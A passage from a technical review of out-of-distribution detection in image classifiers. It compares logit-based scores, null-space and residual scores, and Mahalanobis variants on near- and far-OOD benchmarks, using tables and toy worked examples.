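| EfficientNet-B7 | 79.6 | 64.6 | 82.5 | 86.9 | 88.6 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 81.8 | 71.8 | 83.4 | 87.3 | 88.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 81.1 | 64.6 | 81.3 | 85.8 | 86.6 |

On the first three networks, the nearest-neighbour distance scores 4.6 to 11.3 points below MSP, so contaminated test sets don't fully explain its weakness on near-OOD images. On the other three, it matches or beats MSP. These three classify ImageNet more accurately (above 84%, compared with 80.4% or less), but they also differ in architecture and training, so accuracy may not be the cause. The energy score does much worse than MSP on every network except ResNet-50, so the claim that logit scores do better on near-OOD images is too broad even for convolutional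 networks.

The comparison with cosine similarity is more consistent, with cosine similarity better than the nearest-neighbour distance by 3.9 to 9.5 points on all six networks. Both methods ignore the feature's length, but the nearest-neighbour distance compares its direction with individual training images, while cosine similarity compares it with class means. The result fits the idea that class information helps detect look-alikes, and shows that a score can use that information without using the logits.

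Rozumnyi and colleagues made an even harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. The ReImageNet project had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and assigned none of the 1,000 classes to 2,597 of them. Two annotators reviewed each of these using an AI-generated description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar classes, and a third joined when they disagreed. They confirmed 655 images as OOD, including one of a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. Another 962 showed a training class, and the other 980 remained ambiguous.

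These images come from the same source as the ID images, so a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style. They are also a fairer test than ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because a particular score had failed on them, while these entered the dataset through human labelling errors.

On ResNet-50, the relative Mahalanobis++ distance had the best AUROC, at 74.2%. MSP reached 71.8%, the energy score 71.5% and the nearest-neighbour distance only 54.1%. Mislabelled training images may explain part of the nearest-neighbour result. The labelling process put a barb among the rays in the validation set and could have made similar mistakes in the training set, in which case an OOD image would have close neighbours labelled as ID. On ConvNeXtV2-L, a larger convolutional network with additional pretraining, the nearest-neighbour distance did better than MSP, with 76.9% against 73.5%.

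None of these scores would be reliable in practice. The best detector on ResNet-50 accepted 80.2% of the OOD images at the FPR95 threshold, and no pairing of one of the eight supervised networks with one of the 21 detectors accepted fewer than 64.4%. With 655 images, the standard error of these percentages is at most 1.95 points, too small to change that assessment.

### Far-OOD images other than textures

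Natural photographs don't test how a detector handles images from a broken or covered camera, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests". Each contains 400 artificial images of one simple kind, such as all-black or all-white pictures. They suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images, and they keep the results out of the NINCO average so that readers can still see a failure when the average is good.

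Feature-based methods often fail here. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative form and ViM (which combines the residual with the energy score) each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. On the ConvNeXt-B from the table above, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image, while MSP accepted none. These images are about as far from the training classes as an image can be, so distance alone doesn't give feature scores an advantage. Müller and Hein observed that such images have short feature vectors, which could explain the failures. The results also depend on the network. These methods gave trustworthy results on black, white and grey images with BiT, the network on which Wang and colleagues found the largest split.

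Another difficulty is deciding which datasets count as far in the first place. OpenOOD v1.5 partly based its ImageNet groups on how well existing detectors did, which makes it circular to use those groups to explain detector performance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, instead measure distance with CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared feature space. They use four metrics:

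- The Fréchet distance compares the means and covariances of the ID and OOD image features.
- The Kernel Inception Distance compares the same two sets of features through a similarity function, without assuming a Gaussian shape.
- The image-centroid distance is the angle between an image's feature and the closest class mean.
- The text-alignment distance depends on how well an image matches the closest description of a training class.

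They then use k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the datasets into near, mid and far groups. Three versions of CLIP ordered the datasets similarly on the first three metrics, with rank correlations of at least 0.83, where 1 would mean identical orders. The text metric was unstable, so they never use it alone. The groups also depend on the training data. SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, is in the mid group for networks trained on CIFAR but in the far group for networks trained on Tiny ImageNet. With ImageNet as the training set, the same procedure produces only two groups.

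This removes the circularity, but other sources of confusion remain. The first two metrics ignore class labels and can respond to differences in style as well as content. Each dataset also gets a single label, so zebras and plain fabric in Textures end up in the same group.

With these groups, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that margin-based scores, which depend on how clearly the classifier favours one class, did best on near-OOD images for convolutional networks. Scores based on the geometry of the features, such as fDBD, became more competitive as the distance grew. The shift from outputs to features therefore also appears when "far" is defined without using detector results. But fDBD uses the classifier's decision boundaries, so this result doesn't show that ignoring the classes is an advantage on far-OOD images.

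Cleaner data thus support a narrower version of the original pattern. Class-agnostic distances are weak on near-OOD images, but only with some convolutional networks, and class-dependent feature scores often do better than logit scores there. On textures, the residual score's lead over MSP and the energy score is too large for contamination to explain, though some of it comes from rejecting unusual views of known objects. The results on blank images show that this lead does not extend to all images far from the training classes.

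## Why do logit scores miss texture images?

A score computed from the logits depends only on the part of a feature that affects them. On convolutional networks, much of what makes a texture photograph unusual seems to lie in the rest of the feature. Algebra shows that this remainder exists, but only measurements can show whether textures stand out there.

### What never reaches the logits

If we measure features from the origin o introduced earlier, the constant b drops out and the logits are simply l = Wᵀx. Any feature x then splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

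x = x_W + x_N

The part x_W is a weighted sum of the class weight vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, while x_N is at right angles to every one of them. The logit of class i is the product wᵢᵀx, and wᵢᵀx_N is zero for every class, so

l = Wᵀx_W + Wᵀx_N = Wᵀx_W

The part x_N lies in the null space, so every logit would stay the same even if x_N were a hundred times longer than in any training image.

For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the null space makes up more than half of the feature's dimensions. The 1,000 weight vectors span at most 1,000 of the 2,048 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,048 directions that cannot affect any logit. (A network with fewer feature dimensions than classes, such as ViT-B/16, has no guaranteed null space.)

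The softmax function then removes one more direction. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth write it as p = (Wᵀ)⁺1, where 1 is a vector of ones, in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Moving a feature along p raises all logits by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. MSP and KL matching therefore ignore p as well as the null space. Maximum logit and the energy score do respond to p, because they rise when all the logits rise together.

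### A classifier with three feature dimensions

A toy classifier shows how this affects the scores. It has two classes, with weights (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) and no constant term. Its training features all lie close to the plane of the first two axes, so that plane is the principal subspace and the residual is the size of a feature vector's third entry.

| Image | Feature | Logits | MSP | Energy score | Residual |
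|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | (6, 0, 0.5) | 6, 0 | 0.998 | 6.00 | 0.5 |
| Texture | (5, 0, 4) | 5, 0 | 0.993 | 5.01 | 4 |
| In-between image | (3, 3, 0.5) | 3, 3 | 0.500 | 3.69 | 0.5 |

The texture has eight times the residual of the ID image, but its MSP is less than 0.005 lower. Its energy score is about 1 lower, but only because its first entry is 5 instead of 6. If that entry were 6, its MSP, maximum logit and energy score would all equal those of the ID image. Even a drop of 1 may not be enough to flag the texture, because a score of 5.01 is unremarkable if the energy scores of ID images range from 4 to 8.

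The in-between image, by contrast, has a far lower MSP and energy score than the ID image but the same residual.

### Null space and residual space

In the toy classifier, the third axis is both the null space and the complement of the principal subspace. In a real network these are different spaces, because the weights determine the null space and the training features determine the principal subspace and its complement.

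Suppose the third entry varied between −10 and 10 among the toy classifier's training images. The logits would still not depend on it, but it would be one of the directions in which training features vary most, so a texture image with a value of 4 there would be ordinary. Conversely, training features may vary little in a direction that the logits depend on. An unusual value in that direction would increase the residual and change the logits.

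Zöngür and colleagues used the direction p to check how far the two spaces agree in a ResNet-50. Among the directions that affect the logits, p almost perfectly matches the one with the weakest effect. But p also overlaps with many of the directions in which training features vary most, especially the first. The overall level of the logits therefore varies a lot between training images, and a principal subspace built from these features captures much of that variation.

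They then compared how well the spaces work for detection. They kept only one part of each feature and measured its average cosine similarity to the same part of the most similar training images. With the part outside the principal subspace, the mean AUROC on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets was 71.55%. Moving p out of the principal subspace raised it to 90.62%, and using the null space instead gave 92.20%. The 71.55% doesn't apply to the residual score, which measures the length of the part outside the principal subspace and ignores its direction. Still, the differences are too large to treat the two spaces as interchangeable.

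### NuSA, a score based on the null space

A more direct test of the null-space explanation is to score images by how much of the feature the last layer ignores. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed such a score, called NuSA:

NuSA(x) = ‖x_W‖ / ‖x‖

This score is the cosine of the angle between the feature and the space spanned by the class weights. A value of 1 means the whole feature can affect the logits, and a low value suggests the image is OOD. In the toy classifier, the ID image scores 0.997, the texture 0.781 and the in-between image 0.993.

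Wang and colleagues computed NuSA on BiT, where it reached an AUROC of 95.50% on Textures. This was more than eight points higher than KL matching, which compares the full set of class probabilities, even though NuSA is an angle that contains no information about which class the image resembles. The residual score did better than NuSA on both Textures and iNaturalist.

NuSA is a ratio, so its value can be low either because x_N is unusually long or because x_W is unusually short. The toy feature (1, 0, 0.5) is an example of the second case, with a NuSA value of 0.894 even though its third entry is the same as the ID image's. Short x_W is probably not the main reason for the result on Textures, because the logits would then tend to be low as well, and the energy score should separate the textures better than it does on BiT (81.09%).

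Cook and colleagues also add noise derived from a network's null space to a picture. The result looks badly corrupted to a person, but the network's output doesn't change. Wang and colleagues cite this as evidence that images unlike anything in the training data can keep a high confidence. Cook and colleagues print only one example and report no confidence values, but the conclusion follows because identical logits give identical probabilities. The example doesn't show that natural photographs behave this way, because they constructed the noise to leave the output unchanged.

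Their own detection experiment differed from the later test on BiT. They added the NuSA ratio to the training loss of a small network, whose input came from a convolutional network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The small network learned some of the classes, and the others served as outliers. With five known classes, they averaged the results over all 252 ways of choosing them. NuSA beat several standard outlier detectors but did worse than three methods based on angles or distances to other data points, including nearest neighbours. The outliers came from the same dataset as the known classes, so they were much closer to the training data than textures are.

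### How far textures lie from the principal subspace

Wang and colleagues also report the average residual on BiT for their four OOD datasets. The table shows these averages next to the residual score's AUROC on the same images.

| Test set | Mean residual | AUROC of the residual score |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.76% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.58% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.57% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 97.66% |

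The first three mean residuals are within 11% of each other, while the mean for Textures is 58% above the next highest. The AUROCs are in the same order. There is no corresponding mean for ID images, but an AUROC of 76.76% implies that even the plants in iNaturalist usually have a larger residual than an ImageNet photograph. Textures are unusual because their residuals are much larger than those of other OOD images.

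Zöngür and colleagues suggest two reasons why the null-space part of the feature is informative even though training has no use for it. First, training rewards a network for aligning features with the class directions, and the network may do the same to the features of OOD images, which would make them resemble ID features in those directions. Training doesn't encourage this in the null space, because changes there don't affect the loss. Second, they compare the network's behaviour in the null space to that of a network with random weights, which can still produce features that distinguish images.

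The gradient of the standard loss with respect to a feature is a weighted sum of the class weight vectors, so it has no component in the null space. But the earlier layers produce both parts of the feature with the same weights, so an update that improves x_W will usually change x_N too. The null space also moves as the last layer learns. The comparison with a random network is therefore a hypothesis, and the detection results don't depend on it.

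### When comparing classes removes the evidence

Class information isn't harmful on textures in itself. The trouble comes from scores that keep only the differences between classes.

Suppose the toy classes have mean features (6,0,0) and (0,6,0). The squared distance from the texture (5,0,4) to the first mean is 1 + 16 = 17, and to the second it is 25 + 36 + 16 = 77. The texture's third entry adds 16 to both distances because both means have a third entry of 0. A score based on the smallest distance includes this 16, so the texture's 17 is far above the ID image's 0.25. The 16 cancels in a score that subtracts one class's distance from the other's.

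This explains why the Mahalanobis distance can use class means and still do well on Textures. The relative Mahalanobis distance, however, can lose this evidence. The mean of all the toy training data is (3,3,0), and the texture's squared distance to it is 4 + 9 + 16 = 29. Subtracting 29 from 17 gives −12, and the result would be the same if the third entry were 40. The ID image gets −18, so the texture still looks slightly more OOD, but only because of its first entry.

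The real method uses two different covariance matrices, so the cancellation is not exact. But the two matrices should give similar distances along directions in which the class means don't differ.

Zöngür and colleagues tested the effect of class directions more directly. They used singular value decomposition to sort the directions of feature space by how strongly the weights scale them. They then split the directions into two groups, so that the parts of a training feature in each group have about the same length on average, and applied their cosine similarity score to each part. The table gives AUROC in percent for ResNet-50 on the OpenOOD groups.

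| Part of the feature used | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Directions with a strong effect on the logits | 70.18 | 76.34 |
| Whole feature | 71.75 | 87.77 |
| Directions with little or no effect on the logits | 67.51 | 92.74 |

All three rows use the same score, so the differences come from the choice of directions. Compared with using the whole feature, using only the class directions lowers far-OOD detection by 11.4 points. Removing those directions raises it by 5.0 points, so they were weakening the signal. A signal measured only inside the predicted class's subspace, such as the one Shin and Kim propose for near-OOD images, also discards the evidence outside the class directions.

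The far-OOD figures are averages over three datasets, but results on Textures alone show the same pattern. In a separate test on ResNet-50, the score from the directions with little effect on the logits reached 98.33% on Textures, against 85.99% for the energy score. On MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network, the figures were 96.42% and 85.03%. But on iNaturalist, another far-OOD dataset, the same score did only slightly better than the energy score on ResNet-50 (91.77% against 89.95%) and far worse on MobileNetV2 (70.43% against 88.91%).

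### Why reshaped features help logit scores on textures

ASH computes its score from logits and still does very well on textures, which seems to contradict the null-space explanation. This may be because ASH reshapes the feature based on the individual entries of x, and x_N affects those entries even though it doesn't affect the original logits. In the toy classifier, the texture's third entry is a 4, so it can influence which entries count as large and how much ASH rescales the rest. Information from the null space can therefore reach the new logits.

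Zöngür and colleagues regard this as interference and remove it. They apply SCALE, a rescaling-based successor to ASH, only to the part of the feature that strongly affects the logits. The table compares this version's AUROC with ordinary SCALE's.

| Network and test set | SCALE on the whole feature | SCALE on the class directions only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, iNaturalist | 98.17 | 98.67 |
| ResNet-50, Places | 92.26 | 95.05 |
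| ResNet-50, Textures | 97.37 | 89.09 |
| MobileNetV2, iNaturalist | 94.43 | 97.67 |
| MobileNetV2, Textures | 96.66 | 92.58 |

With both networks, the restriction helps on plants and scenes but hurts on textures. On ResNet-50, the share of textures wrongly accepted at the FPR95 threshold rises from 12.93% to 43.48%. Much of SCALE's success on textures thus seems to come from what counts as interference elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because Zöngür and colleagues also chose SCALE's settings differently, counting the sketches and paintings of ImageNet-R as ID images.

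### Does the Mahalanobis distance need class labels?

If textures and other far-OOD images differ from the training data in directions that have little to do with the classes, a detector should be able to find them without class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) tested this idea, although not on textures, in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* They wanted to explain why the Mahalanobis distance worked very well even though it assumes that all classes share a covariance, which is implausible for a classifier whose decisions depend largely on the angles between features and class weights.

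The marginal Mahalanobis distance uses no class labels. It is the distance from an image's features to the mean of a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the house numbers of SVHN as OOD images, it reached an AUROC of 93.92%, the same as the original method, which uses class means.

They also asked which directions the detection depends on. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the principal components of the features,

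Σᵢ yᵢ² / λᵢ

where yᵢ is the image's deviation along component i and λᵢ is the variance of the training features along it. It is therefore possible to keep only some of the terms. The nine components with the largest variance, which explain about 70% of it, gave the class-based distance an AUROC of 88.09%. The remaining 503 gave 94.05%, slightly better than all 512 together. For the marginal distance, the same 503 lower-variance components gave 93.94%.

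Components 10 to 512 are almost useless for classification. When Kamoi and Kobayashi trained a simple classifier on the first nine components of the whole training set, it reached 94.1% accuracy, as high as with all 512. With components 10 to 512, it reached only 20.5%, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The directions that identify the class are therefore largely different from those that detect house-number images, as the null-space explanation would predict. The first nine components still have some use for detection, though, since 88.09% is well above chance.

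The result also held in a broader comparison of six combinations of network and training set, each tested on three OOD datasets. Here both methods combined several layers and modified the input image. When the researchers tuned them on examples from the same OOD dataset as the test images, the AUROCs with and without labels differed by at most 0.8 points. Most of these AUROCs were above 97%, which leaves little room for a difference.

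When they tuned the methods on a different OOD dataset, the gaps became large, and labels helped in some cases and hurt in others. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, labels raised the AUROC on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, from 93.0% to 98.4%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, labels lowered the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet from 85.1% to 58.4%. These differences probably depend more on how the methods weight the layers than on the value of class labels.

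House numbers are very different from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) uses this pair of datasets as its example of far-OOD and reports that the Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD images. Kamoi and Kobayashi's main result is therefore evidence about far-OOD detection. The BiT results add the missing test on textures. In that test, the residual score, which uses no class labels, did as well as the Mahalanobis distance.

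Later work supports the importance of low-variance directions but finds that some matter more than others. *MaRS* (2026) examined the residual space using medical microscopy images and found that fewer than a third of the residual directions held over 90% of the variance. Relative to ID images, OOD images deviated 1.64 times as much along the remaining, low-variance directions as along the high-variance ones. The plain residual score weights all these directions equally, so it may miss some of the evidence.

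*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) repeated the test on a range of models, again keeping only some of the components. Some models came close to their best FPR with a few components, while others needed most of them. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K got its best result mainly from the low-variance components, so the effect Kamoi and Kobayashi found is not limited to convolutional networks, though it does not occur in every model.

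## Why do class-agnostic scores miss images that resemble a known class?

Suppose a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K receives a photograph of a bird species outside its 1,000 classes. In training, the network learned features that respond to beaks, wings and plumage, because these help separate the known birds. The new species activates most of the same features, so its feature vector stays close to the principal subspace and to the vectors of known birds. Its residual and nearest-neighbour distance are therefore similar to those of ID images. According to Shin and Kim, near-OOD images in general activate the feature directions of their predicted class much as ID images do, whereas far-OOD images mostly do not.

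The bird's combination of features can still show that it is out-of-distribution. It may have the bill of one known species and the breast colour of another, and so match neither well. If the network splits its probability between the two species, MSP falls. The residual can't measure this split, which is why the in-between image in the toy classifier had the same residual as the ID image but only about half its MSP.

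Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a ResNet-50 on 100 of the 200 species in a bird dataset labelled with 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They used these attributes to compute how closely each unseen species resembles the known ones. The maximum logit detected the 32 least similar species with an AUROC of 88.3%, and the 68 more similar species with 79.3%. For aircraft models, the corresponding figures were 90.7% and 82.3%.

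The resemblance of unseen classes to known ones matters much more than their number. On ImageNet, choosing OOD classes for their closeness to the known ones lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen OOD classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by about 0.6 points. Resemblance therefore hurts logit scores too, which leaves open why it hurts class-agnostic distances more.

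The nearest-neighbour distance should be more likely than the residual to detect images that resemble a known class. If the training features form one tight cluster per class, an image whose features fall between two clusters has no close neighbours, so the score can flag it without using class labels.

Class-agnostic scores miss these images partly because the clusters of training features aren't always tight. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found training features with extreme values, far from the centre where most of the others lie. In the feature entry they examined, these extreme values were on average closer to near-OOD images than to ID images. An OOD image that resembles a known class can therefore closely match a few unusual training images.

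Their remedy limits how far each entry of a stored training feature may deviate from its mean. On the iNaturalist plants, which they count as near-OOD, the nearest-neighbour distance on a ResNet-50 originally accepted 30.40% of images at the FPR95 threshold, and the remedy lowered this by 5.65 points. Performance on Textures stayed the same or improved slightly. The remedy uses no class labels, so the part of the weakness it fixes doesn't come from ignoring the classes.

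### One unusual direction among a hundred

A second reason is that a distance adds up deviations along many directions. An image that resembles a known class may be unusual in only a few of them, and ordinary variation in the others then hides those deviations.

Take 101 independent directions in which ID features have mean 0 and variance 1, and an OOD image whose mean is shifted by 3 standard deviations in the first direction only. The total squared distance is

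T = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₁²

For ID images, T has a mean of 101 and a variance of 202. The shift raises the mean to 110 and the variance to 238. The difference in T between a random OOD image and a random ID image therefore averages 9, with a standard deviation of √(202 + 238) ≈ 21. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, which is about 67%. Using only the first term, x₁², as the score would give an AUROC of about 97%.

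The AUROC falls as the number of uninformative directions grows, from about 85% with 10 to about 56% with 1,000, although the image is equally unusual in both cases.

The same addition helps when an image deviates slightly in many directions. If an image is shifted by 1 standard deviation in 100 of the 101 directions, each of those directions alone gives an AUROC of about 64%, and the total gives more than 99.9%. A single distance can therefore be nearly perfect on one kind of image and poor on another. This would produce the split between textures and look-alikes if textures deviate slightly in many directions and look-alikes deviate strongly in a few.

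Real features are neither independent nor equally variable. The Mahalanobis distance comes closest to the example because it rescales the directions to correct for this. The residual and the nearest-neighbour distance don't rescale, so the directions with the most variation dominate their totals. How much the signal is diluted then depends on whether those directions contain it.

Measuring from the nearest class mean, as the Mahalanobis distance does, doesn't prevent dilution, because the sum still includes every direction in which all the classes look alike. To detect an unfamiliar bird, a score has to give more weight to the directions that distinguish classes, or leave out the others.

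### The relative Mahalanobis distance

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, by Jie Ren and colleagues, takes the second route. The method fits two kinds of Gaussian to the training features. The first is the one behind the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, with a mean for each class and a shared covariance Σ. It gives the squared distance M_c(x) to the mean of class c. The second is a single Gaussian for the whole training set, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀, computed without labels. It gives the squared distance

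M₀(x) = (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀)

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the difference, taken for the closest class:

RM(x) = min over c of M_c(x) − M₀(x)

A high value suggests OOD. The method has no settings to tune and leaves the network unchanged.

Subtracting the distances amounts to comparing two probabilities. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared distance, plus a term that depends only on the covariance. If p_c is the density for class c and p₀ the density for all training data, then

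log p_c(x) − log p₀(x) = −½ [M_c(x) − M₀(x)] + ½ log(det Σ₀ / det Σ)

The last term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The score therefore measures how much better the best class fits the feature than a general description of the training set does. The idea came from the team's earlier work on generative models, where an input's probability was an unreliable sign of OOD, and dividing it by the probability under a background model worked better.

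A direction in which all class means coincide cancels out of the difference between the two distances if it is uncorrelated with the other directions. The total covariance Σ₀ equals the within-class covariance Σ plus the covariance of the class means, and the second term is zero along such a direction. An image that deviates by 2 standard deviations there adds 4 to both distances, which leaves their difference unchanged.

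A direction that does separate the classes might have a variance of 1 within each class and a variance of 9 between the class means, for a total of 10. If the overall mean is 0 and the closest class mean is 4, an ID image at 4.5 contributes 0.5² − 4.5²/10 ≈ −1.8, and an OOD image at 1 contributes 3² − 1²/10 = 8.9. The gap between them is slightly larger than with M_c alone, because M₀ is small for images between the classes.

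Ren and colleagues looked for this effect in a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD set. Like Kamoi and Kobayashi, they split the squared distance into one term per eigenvector of the covariance matrix. OOD images had clearly larger distances than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The average distances were similar in the remaining directions, but there were so many of these directions that they made up much of the total. Subtracting the background distance nearly eliminated the terms for these directions and raised the AUROC from 74.98%, for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, to 81.08%.

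Kamoi and Kobayashi found nearly the reverse for house numbers, a far-OOD set, where the low-variance directions detected OOD images better than the nine directions with the most variance. The two experiments used different networks and training sets, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the evidence for near-OOD and far-OOD images can lie in different directions, and that a score that discards either group of directions will miss one kind of image.

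It is less certain why the first 120 directions matter. Ren and colleagues conjecture that these directions contain the features that distinguish classes, and that the rest contain features common to ID and OOD images. They support this with simulated data in which the OOD class differs from the known classes in only one dimension. The ordinary distance gave an AUROC of 83.13% and the relative distance 100%. Because they built this structure into the simulation, it shows that the mechanism is sufficient to cause the failure, but only the measurements on CIFAR are evidence about real features.

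The table shows AUROC in percent on the two CIFAR tasks. "Pretrained" means the network was not trained on the labels of the ID set, so it has no softmax output to compute MSP from.

| Network | ID set | OOD set | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
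| BiT, pretrained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.37 | 84.60 | – |
| BiT, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.70 | 89.87 | – |
| BiT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.37 | 84.60 | 81.04 |
| BiT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.57 | 94.94 | 85.65 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 84.88 | 89.73 | – |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
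| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.87 | 98.82 | 99.50 |

(On CIFAR-100, the two distances have identical values for BiT before and after fine-tuning. This is probably a copying error in one of the original tables.)

On the network trained from scratch, the subtraction adds 6.1 and 1.2 points, which moves the score from behind MSP to less than a point ahead on both tasks. The pretrained BiT gains 3.2 points on each task. The pretrained ViT gains more, 12.7 and 4.9 points, perhaps because its features describe much that is unrelated to the CIFAR classes. On the fine-tuned ViT, the subtraction makes detection slightly worse, and Ren and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning leaves few uninformative directions to remove.

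The benefit doesn't depend on using Gaussians. With a more flexible density model in place of both, the class densities alone gave 76.10% and the ratio gave 78.34% on the task with CIFAR-100 as the training set. As described earlier, the subtraction makes textures harder to detect, because it removes the deviations shared by all classes that make many textures stand out.

### Do more accurate classifiers detect look-alikes better?

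Vaze and colleagues (ICLR 2022) found strong evidence that networks that separate the known classes better also detect unseen ones better. We might expect this if class information helps with look-alikes, but the opposite was also plausible, because an accurate network might have overfitted to its training classes.

Researchers trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and used the remaining classes as OOD images. Classification accuracy and OOD-detection AUROC had a correlation of 0.95 across datasets and three training methods. Part of this correlation must come from differences between the datasets, because classification and OOD detection are both easy on handwritten digits and hard on Tiny ImageNet.

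The ImageNet experiment avoids that problem by keeping the images fixed and changing the network. Its OOD images came from categories in a larger ImageNet collection, sorted into an easy and a hard group by their distance from the 1,000 known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories. SSB-hard comes from the hard group. Across a range of architectures, the correlation was 0.63 for the easy group and 0.88 for the hard one. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. A ViT did better than its accuracy would predict, but its pretraining had included categories from the OOD groups.

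Vaze and colleagues also used better training methods to raise the accuracy of one network, trained on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, from 64.3% to 84.2%. The AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 69.6% to 83.0%. The AUROC evidently depends on how the network reaches its accuracy as well as on the accuracy itself. Longer training with a better learning-rate schedule added 13.4 points of accuracy and 5.2 points of AUROC. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 4.6 points of AUROC.

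They offer two explanations. One is calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and how often it is right. With unlimited data, minimising the standard loss would produce perfect calibration, so a network with a lower test error should be closer to it, and its low confidence should be a better warning. But calibration concerns images of known classes, so a perfectly calibrated network could still be confident about a new species.

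The other explanation concerns the length of the feature vector. For an image x of class c, and leaving out the constant term, the loss is

L = −w_cᵀx + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼᵀx)

When the network classifies a training image correctly, a longer feature vector lowers the loss. When it is uncertain, the loss pushes the logits down, which shortens the feature vector. Vaze and colleagues trained on six CIFAR-10 classes and found that the average feature length grew much more during training for those classes than for the four unseen ones. The softmax cancels much of this difference, so they recommend the maximum logit over the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

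Feature length complicates the distinction between class-agnostic and class-dependent scores. It doesn't indicate which class an image resembles, yet Vaze and colleagues found that it detects the unseen CIFAR-10 classes remarkably well on its own. A class-agnostic score can therefore detect images that resemble a known class if it measures a suitable property, such as feature length. The nearest-neighbour distance discards the length, and Müller and Hein found that the ordinary Mahalanobis distance can respond to it in the wrong direction.

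How much the length contributes depends on the network. In Shin and Kim's tests on ResNet-50, the maximum logit reached 72.51% on SSB-hard and MSP reached 72.09%, so keeping the length helped little.

Later results only partly support the link between accuracy and detection. Among the six convolutional networks that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested on NINCO, the three most accurate did better than the others with the nearest-neighbour distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance, about as well with MSP, and much worse with the energy score. The 2022 result therefore doesn't hold for every logit score across architectures. Vaze and colleagues had themselves found that the trend was less clear at very high accuracies.

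The choice of feature score also matters. Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify bacteria by their DNA and tested it on unseen classes of bacteria. Between an early and a late stage of training, test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, while the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.19% to 53.10%. The AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance rose to 68.98%. This may be because later training added variation that doesn't separate the classes, which the relative distance removes and the ordinary distance counts in full.

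### Ambiguous and confidently misclassified look-alikes

One objection to crediting logits with detecting look-alikes is that networks often classify such images with confidence. In support of this objection, none of Shin and Kim's 18 detectors exceeded an AUROC of 73.02% on SSB-hard with ResNet-50. The next table gives the share of OOD images that some of these detectors accepted at the FPR95 threshold.

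| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.48% | 56.76% |
| Energy score | 76.54% | 60.57% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 78.26% | 52.40% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86.16% | 62.32% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.12% | 78.56% |

On this network, logit scores detect images that resemble a known class better than class-agnostic distances do, but not well. MSP beats the nearest-neighbour distance by 12 points on SSB-hard but still accepts three out of four images. Contamination explains part of this, because some SSB-hard images show a training class, and a detector that treated them like ordinary ID images couldn't exceed an AUROC of about 79%. But MSP also accepts more than half of the images in NINCO, where people checked every image.

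An image can pass this threshold without being classified confidently, because the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, including many that the network classifies with low confidence. AUROC gives a rough upper limit on the share of SSB-hard images that are classified confidently. It measures how often an ID image scores higher than an OOD image, and an OOD image with an MSP above the ID median outscores at least half of the ID images. An AUROC of 72.09% therefore means that at most 56% of SSB-hard images have an MSP above that median. The true share could be far lower.

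It helps to separate the ways in which a look-alike can affect the logits. Consider a network with three classes.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID image | 7, 2, 1 | 0.991 | 7 | 7.01 |
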